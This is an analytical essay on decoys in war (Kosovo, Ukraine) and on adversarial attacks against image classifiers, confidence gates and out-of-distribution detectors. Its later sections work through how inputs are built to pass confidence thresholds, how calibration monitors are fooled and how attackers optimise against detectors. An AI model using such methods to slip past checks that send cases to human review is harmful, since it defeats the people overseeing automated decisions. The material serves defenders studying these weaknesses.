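Judging how well a decoy worked is hard unless someone can inspect what the enemy hit. The 1999 Kosovo war is a rare case in which investigators tried. During NATO's 78-day bombing of Yugoslavia, Yugoslav troops hid their vehicles under trees and in villages, and put out fakes. *How fake guns and painting the roads fooled Nato* (Fisk, 1999) describes some of these tricks. *Nato hits were only a tenth of those claimed* (Dejevsky, 2000) adds artillery pieces made of logs and lorry wheels, and a bridge of plastic sheeting that pilots "destroyed" many times. NATO generally kept its aircraft at medium altitude to avoid ground fire, so a fake only had to look real from that height.

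*Disjointed War*, a study by the research organisation RAND, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *True Blue* (2000) give the conflicting counts of what NATO hit.

| Source of the count | Tanks and self-propelled guns | Armoured personnel carriers | Artillery and mortars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon, June 1999 | 120 | 220 | 450 |
| Yugoslav army, June 1999 | 13 | 6 | 27 |
| NATO, September 1999 | 93 | 153 | 389 |
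| *Newsweek*, May 2000 | 14 | 18 | 20 |

These numbers don't all measure the same thing. NATO counted vehicles that its aircraft had struck, including damaged ones that the Yugoslavs might have repaired. *Newsweek* relied on a draft of the ground survey, which counted wrecks. According to Hansard (2000), the British government told Parliament that investigators had physical evidence of 26 destroyed vehicles in the first category, 14 tanks and 12 self-propelled guns. *Newsweek*'s 14 therefore seems to leave out the guns, and 26 is the fairer number to compare with NATO's 93.

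NATO's revision is more informative than the totals because it shows how investigators classified each claim. Pilots had reported 181 hits on tanks and self-propelled guns. The Independent reported that investigators found 26 wrecks and accepted another 67 hits based on other evidence. They judged 19 claims to be duplicates and nine to be strikes on decoys, and could not confirm the remaining 60.

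Known decoys thus account for only 5% of the claims, surprisingly few given how often writers cite Kosovo as a triumph of decoys. The share would be 38% if all 60 unconfirmed claims were also decoys, and it could be higher still, because some of the 67 accepted hits might have been decoys too. NATO accepted a hit if one other source supported the pilot's report, and that source could be the cockpit video. A video of a bomb hitting a convincing dummy would have supported the pilot's mistaken report.

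The two sides disagreed most about why there were so few wrecks. The article in Air & Space Forces Magazine, by a former consultant to the Air Force on the campaign, argues that the survey came too late. The Yugoslavs had about a hundred heavy transporters and until 20 June to withdraw, and the survey team started work in early July. The article also notes that the 26 vehicles left behind were all beyond repair, as one would expect if the Yugoslavs had taken away everything they could salvage.

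RAND's researchers doubted this. The survey team found no drag marks, and RAND thought that the Yugoslavs had few heavy transporters and little reason to risk them to recover scrap. An arms-control agreement also required Yugoslavia to declare its equipment each year, and its declared tank count fell by only nine, from 1,025 to 1,016. That drop of nine is unreliable, since it is lower than both the 14 tank wrecks on the ground and the 13 losses the Yugoslav army admitted. RAND concluded that the damage was relatively modest, though its extent remained uncertain.

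RAND's conclusion seems more likely, but even if it is right, decoys may not have been the main reason. John Barry, one of the *Newsweek* reporters, wrote in a letter to Air & Space Forces Magazine that NATO had used 956 munitions against the tanks its pilots claimed, and that only 40 of these were precision-guided. Many of the rest must have missed. Barry also quoted the survey team's view that pilots had probably mistaken some civilian vehicles for military ones. Nobody can now tell how many bombs pilots dropped on decoys and how many missed because of cloud, altitude or poor aim.

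In Kosovo, aircrews could not reliably tell what they had hit. British crews had the same trouble at Mannheim in May 1942. Many returned certain that they had bombed the town, and some described its streets and river, but their own photographs showed that nearly all the bombs had fallen on forest fires and possibly on decoy fires.

### Foam drones and expensive interceptors

Since 2024, Russia has mixed unarmed drones into its air attacks on Ukraine. Maurin (2026), in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, describes the foam Gerbera and the wooden Parodiya. Each carries a Luneburg lens, a ball of layered material that focuses radar waves and reflects them back towards their source. The lens makes the radar echo of a cheap, light aircraft similar enough to a Shahed attack drone's for defenders to treat it as a threat. Maurin, who served in a Ukrainian command post and founded a company that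 develops decoys, cites reports that these drones made up half of the attack waves. The headline of a Ukrainian news report he links to gives the share as 40%.

If defenders can't tell decoys from armed drones and fire one interceptor at every drone, a 50% share of decoys doubles the number of interceptors they use per armed drone. A 40% share raises it by two-thirds.

Maurin says a decoy costs under $10,000 and a Western surface-to-air interceptor costs several hundred thousand to several million dollars. At $500,000 per interceptor, the defender spends at least $50 for each dollar the attacker spends. Ukraine has responded with cheaper interceptors, such as the Sting drone, which costs about $2,500, so destroying a $10,000 decoy with one Sting costs a quarter of the decoy's price. Ukraine also builds its own long-range decoy, the Spectr, to wear down Russian air defences.

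A defender who knows about the decoys can still lose money to them. If an interceptor costs $500,000 and an armed drone that gets through does $5 million of damage, firing is worthwhile whenever the chance that a target is armed exceeds 10%. A defender who knows that half the drones are fakes should therefore still fire at every one, as long as the interceptors last. This is Chow's rule with different costs, so spent interceptors are not evidence that a person or classifier was confidently wrong.

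Some decoys on the ground seem designed to produce false certainty. *russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance (Video)* (Defense Express, December 2026) reported that Ukraine's 42nd Brigade had found a dummy Russian rocket launcher in plain view. The brigade's spokesman said the Russians put such dummies near real weapons. When Russian artillery fires, Ukrainian drone operators search for the weapon and may find the dummy first. In another case, the Russians disguised a damaged tank as the one that had just fired and hid the working tank nearby under much better camouflage.

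This is M-deception, and it needs little persuasion because the operators already know there is a weapon in the area. A plausible object in roughly the right place gives them a reason to stop looking. The account comes from one side in the war, and a brigade that saw through the trick, so it is not a reliable guide to how often the trick succeeds.

### What a decoy does to a classifier

A decoy could make a gated classifier confidently wrong if the classifier was trained on data from before the decoy appeared. In an invented example, 95 of every 100 tracks with a certain radar signature are armed drones, and a classifier correctly learns to give such tracks a confidence of 0.95. The enemy then adds a decoy with the same signature for every armed drone. Now only 95 of every 195 such tracks are armed drones, so the correct confidence is about 0.49. The classifier still reports 0.95, so a gate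 set at 0.90 passes every decoy.

The argument's arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that the classifier cannot distinguish the decoy from the real drone. That assumption would have to be tested on the systems now in use. Maurin thinks that deceivers should target the whole automated chain of sensing, classification and decision, but writes that the effect on automated classifiers is "my proposal, not an observed result". This admission is credible because a decoy maker has a commercial reason to claim more. Maurin did observe how a false radio call affected human soldiers.

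Press reports can blur this distinction. Miller (2026), in *Russia ‘uses dummy soldiers’ to fool Ukrainian drones*, reports that Russian troops have put mannequins in trenches. According to the article's summary, AI systems "could" mistake a mannequin for a soldier. That is a plausible prediction about software, not a measurement. Armies are planning on similar expectations. Trevithick (2026), in *Drones Are Creating New Opportunities For The U.S. Army*, reports that deception is becoming a primary task for uncrewed vehicles in the U.S. Army's new concept of operations.

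There is better evidence that classifiers can be deceived in principle. Researchers have used a few pieces of tape to make self-driving systems misread the road, and have computed patterns that make a classifier label a picture of a turtle as a rifle. David Danks, a philosopher then at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in IEEE Spectrum that such attacks are more likely in war than in civilian life, because an enemy has time to prepare them and armies most want to send machines to places where the enemy controls the surroundings.

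Danks recommends keeping a human involved where possible, since people can easily see that a turtle is not a rifle. But surveillance systems collect far more data than people can look at. Some process it on the sensor and may not keep the original image, so a reviewer of a doubtful case might have only the machine's label. Danks therefore worries most that a deceived classifier will give commanders a false picture of the situation, even if they make every decision themselves. A good physical decoy may deceive the reviewer too, as the builders of the dummy launcher intended.

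### Retraining and the reply to it

A decoy may work only until the other side recognises it, since defenders can collect examples, label them as fakes and retrain the classifier. Maurin accepts this, writing that a decoy may exploit a period of first exposure but that a system trained on confirmed examples will label a known fake signature. He suggests, again as a hypothesis, that even then the decoy may take up some of the analysts' attention or the classifier's capacity before it is rejected.

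Retraining is often worthwhile, but its value depends on what the classifier's mistakes cost. Suppose a wave contains 100 armed drones and 100 decoys, and every interceptor hits. A retrained classifier recognises 80 of the decoys but also wrongly dismisses five armed drones, so the defender holds fire on 85 targets. At $500,000 per interceptor, this saves $42.5 million and lets five armed drones through, so retraining pays for itself if each does less than $8.5 million of damage. At $2,500 per interceptor, it saves only $212,500, and the break-even point falls to $42,500 of damage per drone. With interceptors that cheap, it would usually be better to shoot at everything. Cheap interceptors can therefore do more against decoys than a better classifier, if there are enough interceptors and enough crews to launch them.

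Retraining also needs correct labels. Drones shot down over Ukraine fall where Ukrainians can examine them, and foam is easy to tell from a warhead. In Kosovo, the evidence lay in enemy territory until the bombing stopped, and investigators could not confirm a third of the claimed tank hits even after visiting the sites. If an air force had trained a classifier on its pilots' reports, every undetected decoy would have been labeled a tank, and the classifier would have become more confident that decoys were tanks.

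Even with perfect labels, a classifier can only use differences that its sensors detect, and a deceiver has a reason to remove any difference the classifier relies on. Chaff strips, for example, lose speed almost as soon as they leave the aircraft, so later radars measured the Doppler shift, the change in frequency that a moving object causes, and filtered out slow echoes. Attackers responded by shining a jamming signal onto the chaff at the frequency that a fast aircraft would return. Pilots also learned to fly at right angles to the radar beam. An aircraft on that course moves neither towards the radar nor away from it, so the filter may discard it along with the chaff.

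The pilots' trick is the more worrying reply for anyone who plans to retrain a classifier, because once the classifier has learned to ignore a signature, the enemy has a reason to put that signature on real weapons. If a system classifies every Gerbera as harmless with high confidence, the enemy's natural next step is to put a warhead on one.

Critics of autonomous weapons warn that disguised targets could endanger civilians. If weapons attack anything with the heat signature of a tank, the enemy may alter its tanks to resemble buses. Retraining the weapons to recognise the disguised tanks could then lead them to attack buses.

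Each improvement can still help the defender by making deception more expensive. A strip of paper can deceive a radar that measures only echoes, but a decoy that must also match a drone's speed, shape and heat may cost nearly as much as the drone. The cost of checking also matters. *Calibrated Bait* (Gans, 2026), an economic model of decoys in computer security, studies a defender who plants fake access keys among real ones. Using a fake key sets off an alarm, but an intruder can pay to test whether a key is genuine before using it.

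A simplified version shows how the possibility of testing limits the deceiver. Suppose that using a real key gains the intruder G, using a fake one costs L, and a share q of the keys are fake. Without a test, the intruder's average gain is

(1 − q)G − qL

which stays above zero until q reaches G / (G + L). Now let the intruder buy a perfect test for c, and use only the keys that pass. The average gain becomes

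(1 − q)G − c

so testing is the better choice whenever qL is greater than c. A defender who wants the intruder to use keys untested has to keep the share of fakes at or below c / L. If G and L are both 10 and the test costs 2, the largest workable share of fakes falls from 50% to 20%. The intruder benefits from this even without ever running a test.

Gans finds that a test changes nothing if it is burdensome enough, which may help explain the use of decoys in Kosovo. A pilot could have checked a suspected tank by flying lower, but that would have increased the risk of being shot down, and NATO was anxious to avoid losses. The Yugoslavs could therefore put out fakes with little fear that anyone would take a closer look.

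Gans shows that when tests are easier to run, intruders may set off fewer decoys without attacking real keys any less often. A drop in alarms is then a poor sign of safety. Similarly, if an air force retrains its classifier and then hits fewer known decoys, the classifier may have improved, or the enemy may have switched to decoys that nobody has identified yet.

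## How an input can be built to produce a confident error

An attacker with a copy of the enemy's classifier can calculate which features it relies on, whereas the maker of a foam drone has to guess. Engineers train a neural network by calculating the gradient, which is how its error changes with each internal weight. The same calculation shows how the error changes with each pixel of an image or each number in a sensor reading. The attacker can then shift every number slightly in the direction that increases the error.

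A confidence gate does little to stop this kind of attack, because the confidence score is the probability of the top answer. To get a bomber labelled "friendly", an attacker raises the probability of "friendly". Once that probability overtakes the others, it becomes the confidence score, and raising it further takes it past the gate's threshold.

### Small changes that add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained the effect with a linear classifier, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results. With two categories, the total z gives the probability of one of them as

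p = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

which is softmax written for two categories.

Suppose the classifier takes 3,000 inputs between 0 and 1, about as many numbers as a colour image 32 pixels square contains, and every weight is either 0.1 or −0.1. For an honest image, the total for the wrong category is −1, so its probability is 27% and the classifier gives the right answer. The attacker adds 0.02 to each input with a positive weight and subtracts 0.02 from each input with a negative one. Every change moves the total by 0.002 in the same direction, so the total moves by

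3,000 × 0.1 × 0.02 = 6

The classifier's score is now +5, so it gives the wrong answer with 99.3% confidence. Ordinary image files record brightness in steps of 1/255, so the attacker has changed each brightness value by about five steps, which is hard to see.

Random noise of the same size typically moves the total by only about 0.11 (0.002 times the square root of 3,000), because its positive and negative effects mostly cancel. A classifier can therefore do well in tests with noisy images and still fail against an attacker.

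If n inputs have weights of average size m, an attacker who shifts each input by ε can move the weighted sum by εmn. Unless m shrinks as fast as n grows, the attacker can move the sum further when there are more inputs, even though each change stays tiny.

### The first experiments

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, discovered the problem a year before this explanation. They searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a network give a wrong label of their choice, and they succeeded with every image they tried. AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled a series of pictures "ostrich" after changes averaging 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1. On handwritten digits, changes averaging about 0.06 reduced a network's accuracy to zero. Random noise more than ten times as strong made the digits hardly readable, but the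 network still labelled about half of them correctly.

A gate might have caught many of these errors, because the smallest change that alters the label leaves the wrong answer scoring only slightly higher than the right one. In the linear example, the label changes once each input has moved by 0.0033, and confidence at that point is only 50%. An attacker who wants to pass the gate has to keep changing the inputs in the same direction.

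Goodfellow and colleagues built such inputs with the fast gradient sign method, which shifts every pixel value by the same amount, up or down as the gradient indicates. With a shift of 0.25 on images of digits, a maxout network got 89.4% of the altered images wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6%. People could still read the digits easily. On small colour photographs, a similar network got 87% wrong and gave the wrong labels an average probability of 96.6%. Many of these errors would pass a confidence gate set at 95%.

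The attacker doesn't always need a copy of the target. Inputs built against one network often fool another, which researchers call transfer. Szegedy and colleagues found that digits altered to fool one small network fooled a slightly different one between 7% and 20% of the time, depending on which network they attacked first. Those changes were as small as possible, and bigger ones can transfer better. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked two versions of a network with the larger fixed shift and found transfer rates of 20% in one direction and 41% in the other.

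The linear explanation is incomplete. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined the path between an image and its altered version and found that it crosses many regions, each with a different linear rule. This contradicts the assumption that a deep network is linear around an image. The arithmetic still shows how thousands of tiny changes can add up to a large one, and the measured effect on confidence doesn't depend on why it happens.

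The same effect appears in recent tests. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) tested CLIP, a widely used model that matches images to text, on 16 datasets. On most of them, three attacks reduced both the model's accuracy and its measured uncertainty.

Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, attacked 14 photograph classifiers with projected gradient descent (PGD), which alters an image in many small steps instead of one large one. In a random pair of one attacked and one untouched image, the attacked image had the higher confidence score 63% of the time when the attacker could change each pixel by up to two brightness levels, 90% with four levels, and 98% with eight.

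### Confidence in meaningless images

An attacker doesn't have to start from a real image. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) used an evolutionary algorithm to generate images. It altered images at random, kept those that got the highest confidence for each category, and repeated. Within 50 generations, it had produced patterns for all ten digits that looked nothing like digits but that a digit classifier classified with 99.99% confidence.

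AlexNet, which had learned 1,000 categories from 1.3 million photographs, was harder to fool. When the algorithm altered pixels independently, the median confidence was 21.6% after 20,000 generations, although confidence exceeded 99% in 45 categories. Images that the algorithm built from regular patterns reached a median of 88% after 5,000 generations. Many of these contained a fragment of the real object, such as red stitching on white for a baseball. To produce high confidence, an image needed only the features that distinguish its category from the others.

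The algorithm used only the network's confidence scores, not its gradient, so an attacker could run it against a service that returns those scores, given enough attempts. A person would reject most of the images at a glance, but nobody looks at the cases that pass the gate.

An attacker may not even need to search for an input that produces a confident error. Goodfellow and colleagues gave a digit classifier 10,000 samples of pure noise, and it assigned 98% of them to some digit with a probability above one half. Its average confidence in these answers was 92.8%.

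Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that this problem is built into a very common type of network. A ReLU unit leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A network of these units divides all possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and the raw scores are linear within each region.

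Multiplying all the numbers in almost any input by a growing factor α moves the input outward in a straight line. A straight line that leaves one of these regions can't re-enter it, and there are only finitely many, so the input eventually reaches a region that it never leaves. From then on, each category's raw score changes at its own constant rate, and the gap between the fastest-growing score and the others widens without limit. Softmax depends only on those gaps, so confidence approaches 100%. For instance, if the gap between two categories is 0.5α, confidence is 73% when α is 2 and 99.3% when α is 10. The proof requires only that no two categories have identical weights in the final region, and identical weights are very unlikely in a trained network.

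The theorem requires inputs that can grow indefinitely, but pixel values are bounded. Hein and colleagues therefore scaled up random noise until confidence reached 99.9%, then clipped every pixel to the valid range. On four image datasets, the networks still assigned confidence above 95% to between 98.7% and 99.9% of these images. The theorem applies more directly to inputs without a natural ceiling, such as some sensor readings or payment amounts. Rejecting implausibly large values is an easy precaution for such inputs, though it wouldn't have stopped the noise images.

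Some classifiers do become less confident when they are fooled. A radial basis function network gives high confidence only near points it has stored. Goodfellow and colleagues found that one such network misclassified 55.4% of attacked digits, with an average confidence of 1.2% in its errors, so almost any gate would have caught them. But its average confidence on ordinary digits was only 60.6%, and the researchers could not get deeper networks with similar properties to train well.

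### Attacks that leave the answer alone

An attacker can also change the confidence score without changing any answers. *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) describes an attack that slightly alters each image to lower the model's confidence in right answers and raise it in wrong ones. If an alteration changes the predicted label, the attack halves the alteration and tries again.

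EfficientNetB0, one of the models attacked, was 77.7% accurate on 50,000 photographs both before and after the attack. The attack raised its average selective risk over all possible thresholds from 6.9% to 55%, and nearly all of the most confident fifth of its answers were then wrong. Only 22.3% of all its answers were wrong, so this is close to the worst possible result.

The changes were at most 0.005 per pixel, little more than one brightness step. An attack a tenth as large raised the average risk to 29%, but saving the picture as an ordinary 8-bit file would erase those changes. This smaller attack is therefore a threat only if the attacker can alter the pixel values after the system has read the file.

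This kind of attack can't create errors, so against a model that is 99% accurate it can push at most 1% of all cases wrongly through the gate. But it's harder to notice, because a team that monitors accuracy will see no change. It can also flood the reviewers with right answers by making those answers look uncertain. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024) gives the example of an attacker who makes a patient's data look too uncertain for a diagnosis. The attacker doesn't need to know the correct diagnosis.

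A team that monitors calibration may be misled too. In *Calibration Attacks*, Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024) used a method that needs only a model's output scores. When they lowered the confidence of right answers and raised that of wrong ones, expected calibration error on one image dataset rose from 5.2% to 60.6%, which would be hard to miss. But when they only raised confidence, calibration error on another dataset fell from 3.5% to 2.8%, while average confidence rose from 93.6% to 99.2%. Because the model was right 96.6% of the time, near-total confidence in every answer was well calibrated on average, though useless for gating.

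Raising confidence takes more queries than lowering it. Starting from answers with 90% confidence, Obadinma and colleagues needed an average of 37 queries to bring one model to 99%, and 884 to bring another to 97%. Lowering confidence from 90% to below 80% took 9 and 20 queries, respectively. Softmax is part of the reason. With two categories, going from 90% to 99% requires the raw score to move by 2.4, while going from 90% to 80% requires only 0.8. Limiting queries may therefore hinder an attacker who wants errors to pass the gate more than one who wants to flood the reviewers.

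Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, tested four models that answer questions about images. They could change each pixel by up to eight brightness steps, but the model's whole written answer had to stay identical. They tried seven confidence measures, from word probabilities to separate classifiers trained on the model's internal activity.

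Before the attack, a typical confidence measure ranked a random right answer above a random wrong one 72% to 83% of the time. Afterward, the figure was 9% or less for every combination of model and dataset. The attacker in this test had full access to the model and knew which answers were right. An attacker who doesn't know the right answers can assume that confident answers are right and doubtful ones wrong, then lower the model's confidence in the first group and raise it in the second. For the two measures tested this way, the figure was between 26% and 46%, still below the 50% expected by chance.

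One gate was set to accept 10% of wrong answers on untouched images. Under attack, it accepted up to 84.8% of the wrong answers it had previously rejected. After adjustment for the models' normal error rate, the gated system was less accurate than one that accepted every answer.

### Recalibration and stricter thresholds

The most common form of recalibration, temperature scaling, divides every raw score by a number T that engineers choose using data that contains no attacks. It works well for a model that is generally too confident. In the linear example, setting T to 2 reduces the attacked score from 5 to 2.5 and its confidence from 99.3% to 92.4%, so the input still passes a 90% gate.

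With two categories, temperature scaling never changes the order of the cases, so it has the same effect on a gate as moving the threshold. Here it is equivalent to raising the threshold on the unscaled scores from 0.90 to 0.988. Obadinma and colleagues found that their strongest attack raised the calibration error of a model with temperature scaling from 3.4% to 64.3%.

They also proposed a remedy, compression scaling, which moves low confidence scores into a higher and narrower range. It reduced the calibration error after the attack to 21.8%, one of the best results in their tests. But it assumes that low scores under attack mostly belong to right answers. If it keeps the cases in the same order, as its design suggests, the wrong answers still rank above the right ones. At a fixed threshold, the gate would pass more answers, both right and wrong. A lower calibration error is therefore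 weak evidence that a gate is safer.

A stricter threshold forces the attacker to make larger changes. The table gives the shift needed in the linear example, starting from a raw score of −1.

| Threshold | Raw score needed | Shift in each input | Brightness steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (the label changes) | 0 | 0.0033 | 0.9 |
| 0.90 | 2.2 | 0.0107 | 2.7 |
| 0.99 | 4.6 | 0.0187 | 4.8 |
| 0.999 | 6.9 | 0.0264 | 6.7 |

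A threshold of 0.999 stops the original attack, which shifted each input by 0.02, but an attacker who can shift inputs by 0.027 can still pass it. For each nine added to the threshold, the attacker needs to shift the input by only about two more brightness steps, while the operator may lose a large share of the honest cases.

Kalita and Singh's measurements suggest that raising the confidence threshold often does more harm than good. When a model is more confident on the attacked image than on the untouched one in 98% of pairs, a higher threshold removes mostly untouched images. Language models have a similar problem. In *Too Fast to Doubt?* (2026), models misled by planted text were right 36.6% of the time with an average confidence of 76%, and some wrong actions still passed a stricter threshold.

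### Ensembles and adversarial training

An ensemble averages the answers of several models, in the hope that an input built to fool one won't fool the rest. Goodfellow and colleagues tried this with twelve digit classifiers that differed only in their random starting points and training order. The ensemble got 91.1% of the images wrong when the attack targeted all twelve, and 87.9% when it targeted one.

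Galil and El-Yaniv found that ensembles helped more against attacks on confidence. They attacked without access to the target, using other models as stand-ins. The average selective risk of a single network rose from 7% to 44%. For an ensemble of five, it rose from 6% to 28% when the stand-ins had the same design as the target, and to 18% when they had different designs. An ensemble may therefore be worth using if attackers don't know which designs it contains, although its risk still roughly tripled in that case.

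Models in an ensemble tend to make the same mistakes. In one comparison by Goodfellow and colleagues, a deep network and a much simpler one chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time when an adversarial image fooled both. Agreement between such models should add little confidence, much as the German staff should have learned little from several reports that all came from British-controlled agents.

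Adversarial training adds attacked images, with the right labels, to the training data. It reduces errors more than anything else here. Goodfellow and colleagues used it to cut a network's error rate on attacked digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. The remaining errors had an average confidence of 81.4%, so a gate set at 90% would catch some of them, but the average doesn't show how many would get through.

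Other tests were less encouraging. Galil and El-Yaniv concluded that standard adversarial training gave no significant protection against their attack on confidence. Obadinma and colleagues found that it lowered the calibration error after their attack to 43.1%, but also lowered accuracy on honest images from 88% to 79%. Among stronger publicly available models, one had a calibration error that rose only from 19.0% to 20.9% after the attack, but it was right only 62% of the time. At that accuracy, an operator would need to send far more honest cases to people.

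Hein and colleagues changed the training goal so that networks learned to spread their probabilities evenly over all categories on noise, and on the most confidently classified image that a search could find near each noise image. In one network, the share of scaled-up noise images given a confidence above 95% fell from 99.9% to 3.4%, and the error rate on real photographs didn't rise. Average confidence on attacked photographs fell from 100% to 63%, although the networks had never trained on them. On a dataset with 100 categories, however, it only fell to 86%.

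Adding the fooling images to the training data under their own label works less well. When Nguyen and colleagues tried this with digits, the network learned to recognise the old images, but the evolutionary algorithm produced new ones that fooled it, even after many rounds.

Testing a defence against attackers who ignore it can make the defence look stronger than it is. *ReACT-CLIP* (2026), for example, presents a method that corrects CLIP's responses as images arrive, and tests it with four kinds of attack, all designed against the undefended model. Those tests don't show what would happen if the attacker took the correction into account.

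Kalita and Singh tested their check against an adaptive attack, with mixed results. The check applies six mild changes to an image, such as a slight rotation or blur, and measures whether the answer stays the same. Against an ordinary attack of two brightness steps, it ranked untouched images as more stable than attacked ones 83% of the time. They then designed an attack that was also meant to keep the answer stable under these changes, with a limit of four steps. The attacked images now looked more stable than untouched ones, but only 6% of the attacks changed the answer, compared with 98% before. A compromise setting was more dangerous, because 70% of the attacks succeeded and the check ranked the pairs correctly only 67% of the time. They did not try stronger attacks of this kind. On untouched images, the check was also worse than plain confidence at finding errors, so it would be better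 as an addition to a gate than as a replacement.

### Objects in front of a camera

These attackers all edited the numbers that enter the classifier. Someone who can only place an object in front of a camera has less control, because printing alters colours, and distance, angle and light change from one frame to the next. However, their changes can be plainly visible. In the linear example, a sticker covering 5% of the picture affects 150 of the 3,000 inputs. If it moves each by 0.4 in the right direction, the raw score moves by 150 × 0.1 × 0.4 = 6, the same as before.

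*Demystifying Deep Neural Networks Through Interpretation* (2020), a survey, describes a method for printing stickers that fool a classifier. In *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems* (2019), Feldman, Dant and Massey give an example of a picture that fools a classifier when worn.

To pass a gate, an input must both change the label and push the classifier's confidence above the threshold. If printing and viewing angle halve the sticker's effect, the raw score rises from −1 to 2. The classifier then gives the wrong answer with 88% confidence, so a gate set at 0.90 sends the case to a person, who can probably see the sticker. A gate may therefore be more useful against physical objects than against edited files.

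Video reduces this protection. If a system acts on the first frame that passes the threshold, the attacker needs only one frame in which the wrong answer passes. If each frame has a 5% chance of this and the frames are independent, the chance of at least one success in 50 frames is 92%. Real frames resemble their neighbours, so the true figure would usually be lower, and the operator can reduce it further by requiring the same confident answer over many frames. To measure how much protection remains, a trial would have to record the confidence score in every frame, at realistic distances and angles, rather than only count wrong labels.

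An attacker can do much of the preparation in private. Feldman and colleagues point out that few large image models exist and many are public. A developer who adapts one for military use changes only a small part of it, so weaknesses that an attacker finds in the public version are likely to remain in the adapted one. Feldman and colleagues suggest developing models in secure environments, which costs more, and maintaining several different models for the same task.

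## Out-of-distribution detectors under attack

A confidence gate has no rule for an input unlike anything in the model's training data, so even noise can pass it. The obvious repair is to add an OOD detector, which scores how unfamiliar each input looks. With an unfamiliarity score u(x) and a limit v, the gate becomes

act on the answer if s(x) ≥ t and u(x) ≤ v; otherwise send x to a human.

An out-of-distribution detector gives a classifier a "none of these" option for inputs that are unfamiliar by accident. Detectors also catch some deliberate attacks, but they do much worse when the attacker plans for them. Adding a detector seems to make an attacker's job much harder, because an input must both produce a confident error and look ordinary. An image that makes a network call a bomber friendly presumably causes something odd inside the network, which a detector might pick up.

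### Four unfamiliarity scores

The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability, where a low value marks an input as unfamiliar. This is the same as the confidence score, so it adds nothing to a gate that already uses it, though researchers still treat it as the baseline.

The energy score uses the raw scores before softmax discards their overall level:

E(x) = −T · log[ exp(z(1)/T) + … + exp(z(K)/T) ]

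T is a constant, set to 1 here, and high energy means the input is unfamiliar. The radar track with raw scores of 4.0, 1.0 and 0.3 has an energy of −4.07. Subtracting ten from all three scores leaves the softmax confidence at 0.93 but raises the energy to 5.93. Energy can therefore reveal a track that fits every class on the list badly.

The Mahalanobis distance looks inside the network, at the features it computes on the way to an answer. If f(x) is the list of features for an input, μ(c) is their average for category c in the training data, and Σ describes how the features usually vary together, then the score is

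M(x) = the smallest value, over all categories c, of (f(x) − μ(c))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ(c))

With a single feature, the score is the number of standard deviations to the nearest average, squared. If a feature averages 10 for bombers with a standard deviation of 2, a track with a value of 16 is three standard deviations away and scores 9.

A detector can also test whether the answer survives harmless changes to the input. Gursoy and Mansard (2026), in *TriScore*, compare the model's probabilities for an image with those for a mirrored copy and a slightly cropped one. They measure the difference between two sets of probabilities, p and q, with the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

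JS(p, q) = ½ Σ p(k) log[ p(k)/m(k) ] + ½ Σ q(k) log[ q(k)/m(k) ]

where m is the average of p and q. The result is zero if the two sets are identical and 0.69 if they have nothing in common. If mirroring an image changes the probabilities from 0.9 and 0.1 to an even split, the divergence is 0.10.

A successful attack on the gate improves both the maximum softmax and energy scores, which is a serious weakness in both detectors. If an attacker raises the radar's raw score for "friendly" from 1.0 to 9.0, the classifier becomes 99.3% confident in the wrong answer, and the energy falls from −4.07 to −9.01, making the track look more familiar than it did before the attack.

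Kalita and Singh measured this effect using attacks of eight brightness steps that were not designed to avoid detection. Energy ranked the attacked image as more unfamiliar in only 2% of random pairs of one attacked and one untouched image. The Mahalanobis distance did so in 88%.

### Measuring a detector

Those percentages are values of AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen unfamiliar or attacked input a higher unfamiliarity score than a randomly chosen normal one. A perfect detector scores 100%, and random guessing scores 50%. A value near zero means the detector gives the normal input the higher score in almost every pair.

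AUROC summarises a detector's performance over all possible thresholds, but a gate has to use one. If the false-positive rate at that threshold is 5%, the detector wrongly flags 5% of normal inputs, so 10,000 honest inputs produce 500 extra reviews. An operator who can handle that many reviews needs to know how many attacks the detector catches at the same threshold, which AUROC doesn't measure.

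Researchers also disagree about what counts as a positive. Gursoy and Mansard count an unfamiliar input as positive, so a false positive is a familiar input sent for needless review. Some other researchers count a familiar input as positive, so a false positive is an unfamiliar input that the detector accepts. A false-positive rate of 99% means that the detector sends almost all familiar inputs for review under the first definition, but accepts almost all unfamiliar inputs under the second.

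### The attacker's two goals

An attacker who knows about the detector can include it in the calculation. Starting from an image x, the attacker looks for an altered image x′, within some maximum distance of x, that makes this sum as large as possible:

J(x′) = error(x′) + λ · undetectability(x′)

The error term is usually −log p(right answer), which grows as the right answer becomes less probable. The undetectability term grows as the unfamiliarity score falls, and the weight λ sets how much the attacker cares about undetectability.

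When λ is zero, the attacker ignores the detector and only tries to cause an error. When λ is very large, the attacker puts nearly all the effort into making the image look ordinary to the detector, and the image may keep its correct label. The attacker can try several values in between to find one that changes the label without triggering the detector. A fair test of a detector must also try several values, and must count the images that achieve both goals.

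Changing the label and deceiving the detector may conflict less than one would expect. In the linear classifier with 3,000 inputs, the label changed once each input had moved by 0.0033. An attacker allowed four brightness steps can move each input by 0.0157, so changing the label uses only about a fifth of the allowance and leaves the rest for deceiving the detector. Passing a confidence gate set at 0.90 uses about two-thirds of the allowance, which leaves about a third.

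### Results from 2017 to 2022

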